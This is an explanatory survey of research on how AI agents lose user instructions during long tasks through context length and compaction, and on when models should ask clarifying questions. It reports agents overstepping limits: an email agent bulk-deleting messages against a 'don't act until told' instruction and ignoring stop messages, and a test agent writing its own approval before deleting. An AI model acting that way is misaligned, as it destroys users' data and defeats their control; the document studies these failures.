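Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, let a language model choose which part of a demonstration to view. GPT-6 Astra plans the task and calls a VLA for difficult movements such as grasping. Before it acts, it sees 16 images from the demonstration and a written outline of the demonstration's phases. Later, it can request clips of up to 20 frames, for example of the first grasp. The demonstration comes from a different layout, and Astra is prompted to find the objects with its cameras rather than rely on their positions in the video. This might avoid one of the suspected problems in the RoboDojo experiment.

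They tested four versions on two sets of long simulated tasks. In one set, the instruction asked for something different from the original task, and in the other, objects had changed places. All versions also had written notes from earlier attempts.

| What Astra received | Changed instruction | Moved objects |
|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 85% | 72% |
| Notes and 16 images | 86% | 74% |
| Notes and the whole video | 84% | 66% |
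| Notes, images, outline and clips on request | 90% | 84% |

Astra did worse with the whole video than with notes alone, even though the video contained every frame in the clips. The sets are small, with 50 attempts in each cell except the notes-only cells, which come from separate runs. The comparison also overstates the value of choosing clips, because the outline contained information from the simulator, including the conditions for success, and some of the gain may come from that text.

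Astra used the clips mainly to solve problems. Bao and colleagues read its messages before 100 of its requests and found that 68 followed a step that had gone wrong. In one case, its gripper closed on top of a coffee pot. Astra requested the clip of the grasp, which showed the demonstrator holding the pot by its handle, and then gripped the handle too. But it couldn't fix every problem this way. It requested an average of 4 clips in successful attempts and 21 in failed ones, where it often returned to the same grasp without getting closer to completing it.

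## How do language models lose instructions in long tasks?

GPT-6 Astra could look up a forgotten part of a demonstration because the video was still available outside its context. An instruction that a user types during a long job often exists only in the context, so an agent can't look it up elsewhere. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search or a file edit, reads the result and decides what to do next. As the agent works, the instruction can stay in the context but have less effect, or software can remove it to make room. Either way, the agent may delete a file that the user told it to keep.

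### Instructions that are still in the context

Early research looked at how a model's use of information depends on where that information appears in a long prompt. In the best-known experiment, from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), models had to answer a question from one document among many. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), they did worst when the document was in the middle and better when it was near the beginning or the end. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input. In long inputs, they often found a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start, where users tend to put their instructions.

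A model can also find the relevant text and still use it poorly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts of a problem and the question about them. Llama 3.1 8B could still reproduce 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

Filler lowered accuracy even when it wasn't distracting. When the researchers blocked the model from reading the filler, so that only the distance between the facts and the question changed, accuracy at adding three numbers fell from 97% to 47%. Accuracy also fell when the facts came right before the question, after thousands of blank spaces. GPT-4o was less affected. With blank spaces as filler, it made no mistakes on the sums and lost 7 points on mathematical word problems.

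These experiments tested problem solving, with models that are now old. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a more direct test of instructions. A constraint, such as a ban on sending emails, appears at the start of about 100,000 tokens of agent work. The model then receives a request and two possible responses, only one of which respects the constraint. The table shows how often three models chose the response that respected it.

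| Model | No constraint | Constraint at the start | Constraint right before the request, after a short summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1% | 65.1% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 44.5% | 45.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 37.9% | 39.3% | 99.4% |

A constraint at the start made almost no difference for Qwen3 and Gemma. All three models followed it nearly every time when it came right before the request. But in that case a summary had replaced the 100,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of length. These models are also fairly small, and stronger ones may do better.

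### How many instructions can a model follow at once?

Users often add instructions as a job goes on. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten user turns. The user stated one to three format requirements during the conversation, and the final response had to meet all of them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this in 48.4% of tasks. The length of the conversation had no detectable effect, and models broke early requirements no more often than recent ones. But most models succeeded only about a third as often with three requirements as with one.

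Every extra requirement is another chance to fail, so this drop doesn't show that the requirements interfere with each other. If a model met each one independently 41% of the time, it would meet all three in 7% of tasks, about a sixth of its original rate, but the actual rate fell only to a third. The selection of tasks may partly explain this, since Xu and colleagues included only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once. They also mention a benchmark called SEQUOR, in which accuracy does fall over conversations of 50 turns, so ten turns may be too few to show an effect of length.

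Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested for interference more directly in *LIFT*. They had models write documents with requirements attached to particular sections, and measured how the score for one section changed as they added requirements to others. In strong models, requirements for different sections hardly interfere. GPT-5.5's score fell by about 1.5% per step and Kimi K3's by 0.4%, but GPT-5 nano's fell by 5.5%.

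The results were different for requirements that applied to the whole text. In the table, a score of 1 means the model met every requirement.

| Model | Few requirements per section | Very many per section | Requirements for the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

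The strong models did worst in the last column, although those tasks had only about a tenth as many requirements. The comparison is imperfect because these tasks also had no outline. But a requirement for the whole text is plausibly harder to meet, since the model can break it anywhere. An instruction like "Don't delete anything until I say so" is similar because it applies to every step of a job.

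*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports a much lower limit of five or six simultaneous constraints for all 15 models tested. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. That study counts a response as a success only if it meets every constraint, whereas Goldstein and colleagues give credit for each one met. The stricter score is the relevant one for a user who needs every constraint met. If a model meets each constraint 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it would meet all ten constraints in 74% of responses and all twenty in 54%.

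Even strong models follow rules less reliably when the list is much longer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 test that gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a certain keyword. The strongest models did consistently well up to a point and then declined more sharply.

### How truncation and compaction work

When an agent's context fills up, the software that runs the agent has to shorten it. One way is truncation, which drops the oldest messages. An instruction from the start of the job is then among the first things to go. Compaction instead replaces the history with a summary, usually in four steps:

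1. After each turn, the software compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold, often 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. Once the context reaches the threshold, the software pauses the agent and asks a model, usually the same one, to summarise the work so far.
3. It starts a new context with the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever set up the agent), the summary and a request to continue.
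4. The agent carries on from there, without the user's earlier messages or anything else that the summary left out.

Some software compacts at fixed intervals instead. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that waiting until the window is nearly full leaves outdated and mistaken text in the context for longer, while a fixed interval may end in the middle of a subtask.

A summary can change an instruction as well as omit it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. After it finished the first file, the summary changed its task to removing the function everywhere. The agent did so and broke the code. Omissions, however, account for roughly 90% of the compaction failures in the paper's tests. The agent cannot notice either kind of error because it no longer has the original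 text to compare with the summary.

### Which rules do the summaries leave out?

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested compaction on jobs that can take an agent hours. They ran four models in the same open-source coding agent, OpenCode. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have context windows of about a million tokens, and the fourth, GPT-5.3-Codex, has one of 400,000.

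The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce the results of a research paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do better on a given test. The experiment used three papers, two programs and six combinations of small model and test, with two runs for each task and setting.

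The researchers also used ProgramBench to measure lost instructions, because its prompt contains three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appear only in the user's first message, so after a compaction they stay in the agent's context only if the summary repeats them. For this analysis, the researchers added a third program and had another model check every summary for each rule.

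On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, though the numbers varied greatly between models. The agent writes each new summary from a context that begins with the previous one, so a lost rule is not restored. Rules were lost even though the summarisation prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

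| Model | Rules missing per summary | At least one missing | All three missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

These differences make the rising average harder to interpret. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the benchmarks and Opus about 5 times, so later summaries come disproportionately from the models that drop more rules. Part of the rise may reflect this change in the mix of models rather than gradual loss. The checks seem reliable, since one of the researchers read 110 summaries and mostly agreed with the judging model, though it tended to be slightly too lenient.

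Salle and colleagues studied instructions from real users in 44 coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. They identified 269 instructions that were still in force when a compaction happened, and 81% of them survived in the next summary. The loss rate was 6.2% for descriptions of features to build, 35.9% for instructions about how to work (such as pausing for review between stages), and 36.8% for limits on what the agent could change or do. With a second judging model, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but feature descriptions still survived best.

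The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. An agent building a program may therefore leave out the rule against copying the original, because it needs that rule to do the job correctly but not to keep building.

### Why did the task scores hardly move?

Compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no meaningful difference to the scores of Opus and GPT-5.4. Gemini compacted too rarely for its results to be informative. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to the threshold, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest one and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

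Salle and colleagues also compared five methods at the lowest threshold. None was clearly better than an ordinary summary on any benchmark, and some hurt performance on PaperBench.

| Method | How it works | PaperBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | The agent's own model writes it | 0.59 for GPT-5.4, 0.38 for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Clearing tool output | A placeholder replaces old tool results, in addition to summaries | Close to the ordinary summary |
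| Saving the history | The agent also gets a file with the full history | GPT-5.3-Codex fell to about 0.24 |
| Removing reasoning | The summarising model doesn't see older reasoning | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43 |
| Smaller model | Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18 |

The million-token models' scores could stay stable even as rules disappeared, because in these benchmarks the goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work stays on disk. After a compaction, the agent can read its own files to find out how far it got.

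In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such files help. They interrupted coding tasks three quarters of the way through and removed the whole history. An agent that continued from the files as they stood at the interruption solved 71.9% of the tasks, compared with 15.6% when it started from the original files. In search tasks, where most findings exist only in the context, later compaction did more damage. Success averaged 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through and 34.6% at three quarters. In coding tasks, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points.

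The agents had solved every coding, search and office task in all three attempts without compaction, but after compaction they succeeded in only 56.7% of attempts on average. With the best of the 12 summarising models, Claude Opus 5, they succeeded in 68.5%. The agents received the original task instruction again after each compaction, so these failures mainly reflect the loss of other information about the work.

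An agent's files show its progress but not a rule against using the internet, and tests of the finished program don't show whether the agent broke that rule. When Salle and colleagues gave every rule-breaking run a score of zero, scores did fall as the number of compactions rose. Runs without compaction scored 0.03 below the task average, and runs with 32 or more compactions scored 0.28 below it. But runs with many compactions also tend to be longer, which gives the agent more time to break a rule.

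A closer analysis found no clear evidence that losing a rule leads to breaking it. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary had dropped it, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary had kept it. In the coding sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 lost instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 surviving ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. Ten of the 12 Opus runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction, so forgetting can't explain those violations.

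### Why did another study find that only 17% survive?

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses than the 19% in the coding sessions. On average, only 17% of constraints survived compaction. They inserted 15 constraints into long histories of chats, web research and agent work with tools. Most histories had about 100,000 tokens, but those for GPT-5.4-mini had 220,000. The table shows how many constraints survived with some of the methods.

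| Method | Agent work | Research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a heading for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a heading for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% matches the simple average over eight methods and three kinds of history, so it depends heavily on which methods the researchers included. It also isn't directly comparable with the 81% from the coding sessions, because that figure includes descriptions of features, while all of Wang and colleagues' constraints concern how the agent should work or respond. About 64% of working instructions and limits survived in the coding sessions, so the gap to explain is between 64% and 17%.

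One reason may be where the constraints appear. Wang and colleagues put them in the first user message, whereas real users give instructions throughout a session. In agent work with gpt-oss-120b and the heading for constraints, 36% of constraints survived when they came at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end.

The summaries were also short, averaging 1/182 of the history's length at 100,000 tokens, and they hardly grew as the history got longer. In agent work, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one. Survival in agent work reached about 90% for the shorter histories and was far lower for the longer ones.

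The artificial set-up could be another reason. The average chat history combined about 128 separate conversations, and a constraint such as using metric units had little to do with most of them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in a further test with 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

Differences between the summarising models could explain much of the gap. In ProgramBench, with the same rules and the same summarisation prompt, Opus kept 83% of the rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. The coding sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models. No experiment has separated these causes, so neither 17% nor 81% is a good general estimate of the share of instructions that survive.

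### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, described an apparent case of this failure in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. Yue had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to an email account and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told to. This had worked well with a small test inbox, but with the real one, the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

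According to Yue, the size of the inbox triggered compaction, which lost the original instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents this as Yue's account, not as an established cause. The explanation fits what is known about compaction, but losing the original instruction wouldn't by itself explain why the agent continued after several new messages telling it to stop, as a screenshot shows.

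Wang and colleagues built a test modelled on the incident. An agent running gpt-oss-120b had to go through 460 emails and suggest deletions without carrying them out. The emails totalled about 157,000 tokens, and compaction happened at 100,000. They ran the test 20 times and, after compaction, continued each run in five ways with neutral messages such as "Keep going."

The agent deleted nothing before the compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. In 75 continuations, the summary had omitted the constraint, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it. These percentages are rough because the 100 continuations came from only 20 independent summaries.

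Still, the experiment is better evidence than ProgramBench that losing a constraint can change behaviour. The difference may be due to the tasks. An agent that has forgotten the instruction to wait for permission has an obvious reason to delete the emails it has just selected, but an agent that has forgotten a ban on internet access may have no need to go online.

### Keeping constraints outside the summary

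The simplest fix is a better summarisation prompt. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every user constraint that should still apply. In the chat histories, the share of constraints preserved rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3, so most were still lost.

Keeping lasting instructions in a separate list worked much better. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether it contains an instruction meant to last. If so, the model adds a one-sentence version to the list. After each compaction, software attaches the list to the end of the summary. Between 90% and 95% of constraints made it onto the list. Compliance rose from about 54%, which is close to guessing on a test that offered two responses, to between 93% and 96%.

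Constraints would probably be harder to recognise in real conversations than in the test, where each one began with a phrase saying that it applied for the rest of the session. The description of the method also includes no step for removing a constraint. If a user forbids deletions and later allows them, the old ban could stay on the list and confuse the agent.

Putting rules known in advance in the system prompt may be enough to preserve them. OpenCode copies the system prompt into every new context, whereas the ProgramBench rules were in a user message that compaction discarded. Saving the whole history to a file is a weaker safeguard, because the agent won't check the file without some sign that information is missing.

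In *Slipstream*, an agent keeps working with its full context while another model summarizes that context. A judge then tests whether the summary contains what the agent relied on in its next few steps, and the software corrects the summary if it doesn't. This raised success on coding and search tasks by up to 8.8 percentage points. The method seems less suited to prohibitions, since a ban on deleting files may have no visible effect on the next few steps but still matter an hour later.

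### Clearing old tool output

Software can also free up space without rewriting the user's messages. The agent histories in Wang and colleagues' tests averaged nine user turns in 100,000 tokens. Most of the rest was the agent's own text and tool results, so keeping user messages word for word will often take little space.

Salle and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a placeholder replaced old tool results while the original prompt stayed in the context. On coding tasks, this worked as well as summaries and cost less. Salle and colleagues' own version still relied on summaries when the context filled up, so it could lose rules too.

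*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) presents an alternative to summarising the whole history. The agent marks each stretch of work as either exploration or action. When space runs out, software removes old material by fixed rules, starting with actions whose effects are already stored in files, but never removes user messages. In one continuous session, an agent completed 89 tasks over 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with running the tasks in separate sessions.

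The method depends on the agent marking its work correctly. If it labels exploration as action, the software may delete information that the agent still needs. Deletions can also add computation. AI services often reuse their work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so a deletion in the middle forces them to process the following text again. If the user's messages alone exceed the limit, the software can only report the problem.

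Keeping the original messages preserves an instruction but doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it. Constraints at the start of 100,000 tokens had little effect on the smaller models, so it would make sense to also repeat them near the end of the context. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the inbox agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one case, it wrote its own approval and then acted on it. For actions like deletion, it is safer for the email software to require the user's confirmation, which the software in the experiment didn't do.

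## When should a model ask what an ambiguous instruction means?

Asking the user to confirm every deletion would have protected the inbox, but with 460 emails, that would have been about as much work for the user as sorting them by hand. Whether a model should ask depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do.

Imagine a table with a blue mug and a white one, and a user who asks a robot for "the mug". The robot gives the blue mug a probability of 0.7. Bringing the wrong mug costs 10, in whatever units suit the user, and answering a question costs 1. Guessing blue costs 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, so the robot should ask. If p is the probability of the likelier reading, L the cost of a wrong action and q the cost of a question, asking is better when

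(1 − p) · L > q

With these penalties, the break-even probability is 0.9. If the penalty for the wrong mug were only 2, asking would never be better, because even a fifty-fifty guess would have an average penalty of 1.

The calculation assumes that the probabilities are right and that the user's answer always leads the robot to the right mug. A robot that wrongly gave the blue mug a probability of 0.95 wouldn't ask, and its average loss would be 3 instead of 1. If the user's answer led the robot to the wrong mug one time in five, the average loss from asking would be 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, the same as from guessing.

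A question can also get a clear answer that makes no difference. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. The user's airline preference can't affect the choice, but an arrival deadline can. The method measures a question's value by continuing the same conversation several times with the question and several times without it, then comparing the average results. This value depends on the agent, since one that misuses the answer may do worse than if it hadn't asked. A small Qwen model trained on such comparisons had the best average score in all ten test settings.

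### How KnowNo sets a threshold

A language model's probabilities are often unreliable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into sets of options with a known error rate. The paper's system, KnowNo, is an early and influential example of a robot that decides when to ask.

In their example, a person asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and its probability for each letter is that option's score.

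The designers set the threshold using about 400 practice scenarios in which they have marked the correct option. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method picks the highest threshold that the correct option reached in at least 341 of the 400. The designers then lower it slightly so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability over the random draw of scenarios.

In use, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. It acts if exactly one option passes and asks otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and the other three options 0.05 each, two options pass and the robot asks which bowl to use. It can't discard either one, because correct options often had scores this low in the practice scenarios. If the plastic bowl scores 0.85 and the metal bowl 0.10, only the plastic bowl passes and the robot acts.

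The cost rule can give a different answer from KnowNo. If 0.85 were the true probability, guessing would cost 1.5 on average with the costs from the mug example, which is more than asking would, so the robot should ask. KnowNo is designed to reach a target success rate rather than the lowest cost, so it counts putting a metal bowl in the microwave as no worse than a harmless mix-up.

KnowNo guarantees that the robot ends up with the correct step in at least 85% of new scenarios. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but the robot then has to ask more often. It requires that the new scenarios come from the same distribution as the practice ones and that people answer correctly. The 85% is an average over all scenarios, so the failures could all involve one kind of instruction. In tests, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with.

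### Do current systems notice ambiguity?

KnowNo uses separate software to apply the threshold for asking a question. Many agents have no such software and rely on the model to detect missing information.

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 240 tasks in 25 apps. (Tamkin and colleagues' AmbiBench is a different test.) The instructions have four levels of clarity. For example, a detailed instruction lists the steps for ordering a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. A standard one gives the same order without the steps, an incomplete one names only the meal, and an ambiguous one asks for "a hamburger meal". The agent AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the tasks with detailed instructions and none of those with ambiguous ones.

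That zero doesn't show that AutoGLM missed the ambiguity, because its software gave it no way to ask. Guessing was also bound to fail, since the designers chose missing details that differed from the app's defaults. If the app defaults to Coke, for example, the user wants Coke Zero.

The agents that could ask questions are better evidence, and they rarely asked. Qwen3-VL obtained 2.4% of the missing information through questions, UI-TARS 12.0%, and the better of two versions of an agent called Fairy 17.7%. Fairy completed 26.2% of the tasks with incomplete instructions, more than agents that were better at following detailed instructions. When the researchers reran tasks Fairy had completed without letting it ask questions, it failed all of them. These agents ran on small or older models, so agents running on current models may do better.

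Robots have similar problems. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, had 50 people write 500 questions for a household robot, and 32.4% lacked information the robot would need. They then built a test with 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer and the same number of answerable ones. The table shows how often the best model and people correctly declined.

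| Reason to decline | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit the description | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| The answer depends on taste | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| The question assumes something false | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| The robot would have to move or open something | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The robot's recordings lack the information | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| All questions | 42.8% | 91.2% |

The model usually detected when its recordings lacked the answer, but almost never detected when a question about "the white cabinet" could refer to several cabinets. No other model in the test scored above 11% on these ambiguous questions. A model could therefore do well overall at identifying questions it can't answer and still miss the kind of ambiguity in the mug example.

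In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested instructions instead of questions. They wrote 6,069 instructions for 1,250 photographs, covering eight reasons not to act. Some instructions were ambiguous and others were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Gemini 2.5 Flash refrained from acting in 39.0% of cases, more than any other model tested. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model for planning robot actions, did so in only 16.5%.

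With better prompting, the robot planner's figure rose to 93.6%, so it could evidently recognise most of these problems but went ahead by default. However, the robot should hold back on every instruction in the benchmark, so one that refused everything would score 100%. The 93.6% alone therefore doesn't show whether the prompted planner would still carry out clear instructions.

An agent may also ask at the wrong moments because it confuses a hard task with an unclear one. A shopping agent can be unsure because hundreds of shirts look alike or because the user never gave a size, but only the missing size is a reason to ask. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report two numbers at every step, one for confidence in the next action and one for how unclear the request was. The agents asked for clarification when they rated the request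 too unclear. Half the test tasks lacked important details. On simulated household tasks, a score that penalizes both missed and needless questions was on average 73% higher than when agents reported a single confidence number.

### Choosing between acting, asking and refusing

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the cost rule to robots and adds the option of refusing. The robot's operator fills in a table of costs, such as this one.

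| | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. If an instruction has an 85% chance of being clear and a 15% chance of being ambiguous, the expected penalty is 0.75 for carrying it out, 0.85 for asking and 3.85 for refusing, so the robot carries it out. If the 15% is instead the chance that the instruction is unsafe, the penalties are 3, 1.15 and 3.4, so the robot asks. To carry out an instruction, the robot needs the probability that it is clear to exceed 83% if it might otherwise be ambiguous, and 95% if it might otherwise be unsafe.

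CATWAY gets the probabilities by having a language model classify the instruction ten times and then rate its ambiguity, feasibility and risk. It combines these answers with a formula fitted to 432 household instructions. Derner kept the formula fixed and tested it on other household instructions, on instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot, and on an existing set of smart-home instructions. The tests used Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without reasoning. The table shows the average cost per instruction.

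| Method | Household | Factory arm and delivery robot | Smart home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses an action | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Model chooses after reading the costs | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Conformal rule adapted from KnowNo | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |

CATWAY did best on household instructions, but elsewhere the conformal rule did about equally well. Neither method carried out any of the 142 unsafe instructions. CATWAY asked more questions and carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the model simply chose an action. Telling the model the costs also helped considerably, and takes one model call per decision instead of eleven.

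Repeating the same question to a model is not a reliable way to measure its confidence. Without reasoning, Gemma gave the same answer all ten times for 98% of the practice instructions, but some of these unanimous answers were wrong. A version of the method that used only the ten answers therefore learned to treat unanimous answers as unreliable, and with Gemma it never carried out a clear instruction. For the factory arm and the delivery robot, all 42 of Gemma's unanimous "clear" answers were right, so the method's questions about those instructions were unnecessary.

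The experiment covered only decisions about text, with scripted replies and no moving robots. Derner also chose CATWAY from 120 variants by a rule written after seeing test results. The choice used only practice data, but the figures may still overstate the method's performance somewhat.

### When the details arrive one at a time

Users don't always know everything they want at the start, so a task may become clear only over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, average performance fell from 90% when models received the whole instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations.

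In one of their examples, a user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. After learning that Jay makes 20 an hour, a model might answer three hours. The user finally reveals that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. Models often gave a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on that answer when new information arrived. After a wrong answer, they could try again as long as the user had more to reveal.

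The models did worse mostly because they became less consistent. Their best conversations were only slightly worse than their best with complete instructions, but the gap between their best and worst conversations grew a lot. The models weren't told that the information would come in pieces, which is realistic but may have encouraged them to answer early. Since they did much better with complete instructions, a user who has worked out the details may get better results by starting a new conversation and putting everything in one message.

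The strongest models in that study date from early 2025. A newer test from Scale AI, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), gives coding agents tasks with gaps in the information that the agents can discover only as they work. Its score combines the share of questions that were useful with the share of gaps the agent asked about. An agent that asks ten questions, four of which address four of the five gaps, scores 53%. Advanced agents that do well with complete information fail badly on these tasks. Some never notice the gap, while others notice that something is wrong but still make the mistake. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on this score improved both its questions and its success rate, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task.

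### Late questions and hard questions

A clarifying question can come too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much a clarification helps at different points in a long task. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Agents that received any kind of clarification after the midpoint did worse than agents that never asked, possibly because a late correction disrupts work without leaving enough time to redo it.

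An agent can't ask everything at the start because some gaps appear only during the work, as in HiL-Bench. It makes sense to settle the goal before starting and to look through the materials early, while answers to questions about them can still help.

Several vague questions can also take more of the user's time than one precise question. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed or blurred information in 750 programming problems and counted the turns agents needed to recover it. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical details and averaged 1.5 turns per recovered detail, while Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.4. The replies came from a fixed script, so the test doesn't measure how much effort a real person would need to answer the questions.

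In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out that KnowNo assumes people always answer correctly. Their robot identifies an object by asking about the feature that best separates the candidates. If two of four books are red and two are blue, asking about colour halves the options. If every book has a different title, asking for the title identifies the book at once, but the user may not remember it.

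To find out which features people remember, the researchers had 1,200 participants look at a picture of an object, close it and rank the object's features. When two features separate the candidates equally well, the robot asks about the more memorable one. In a test with 120 scenes, the method identified the right object 88.5% of the time. But memorability only breaks ties, so the robot would still ask for the title of the book. The cost rule suggests a better compromise, in which the chance of a wrong answer counts as part of the question's cost.

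### Should a model look beyond the instruction?

Sometimes the user can't supply the missing information. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, describe a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to add a feature that retries the payment. The records show that the first payment usually went through and only the confirmation got lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so asking what they meant wouldn't help, but the agent can find out by reading the records.

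Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needs and combine it with other evidence from the project. In 100 coding sessions with real users, they found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself.

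The TiGanEval benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. The first instruction covers at most two of the five, but the agent can discover the others from files, records or experiments. One version prompts the agent to follow the instruction literally, and another prompts it to treat the instruction as evidence. A third uses the evidence prompt with an instruction that states every requirement. When a submission based on a partial instruction fails, a simulated user describes a problem, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again up to three times. The table shows how often four of the models met all five requirements.

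| Model | Literal, first try | Evidence, first try | Evidence, within four tries | Complete instruction, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |

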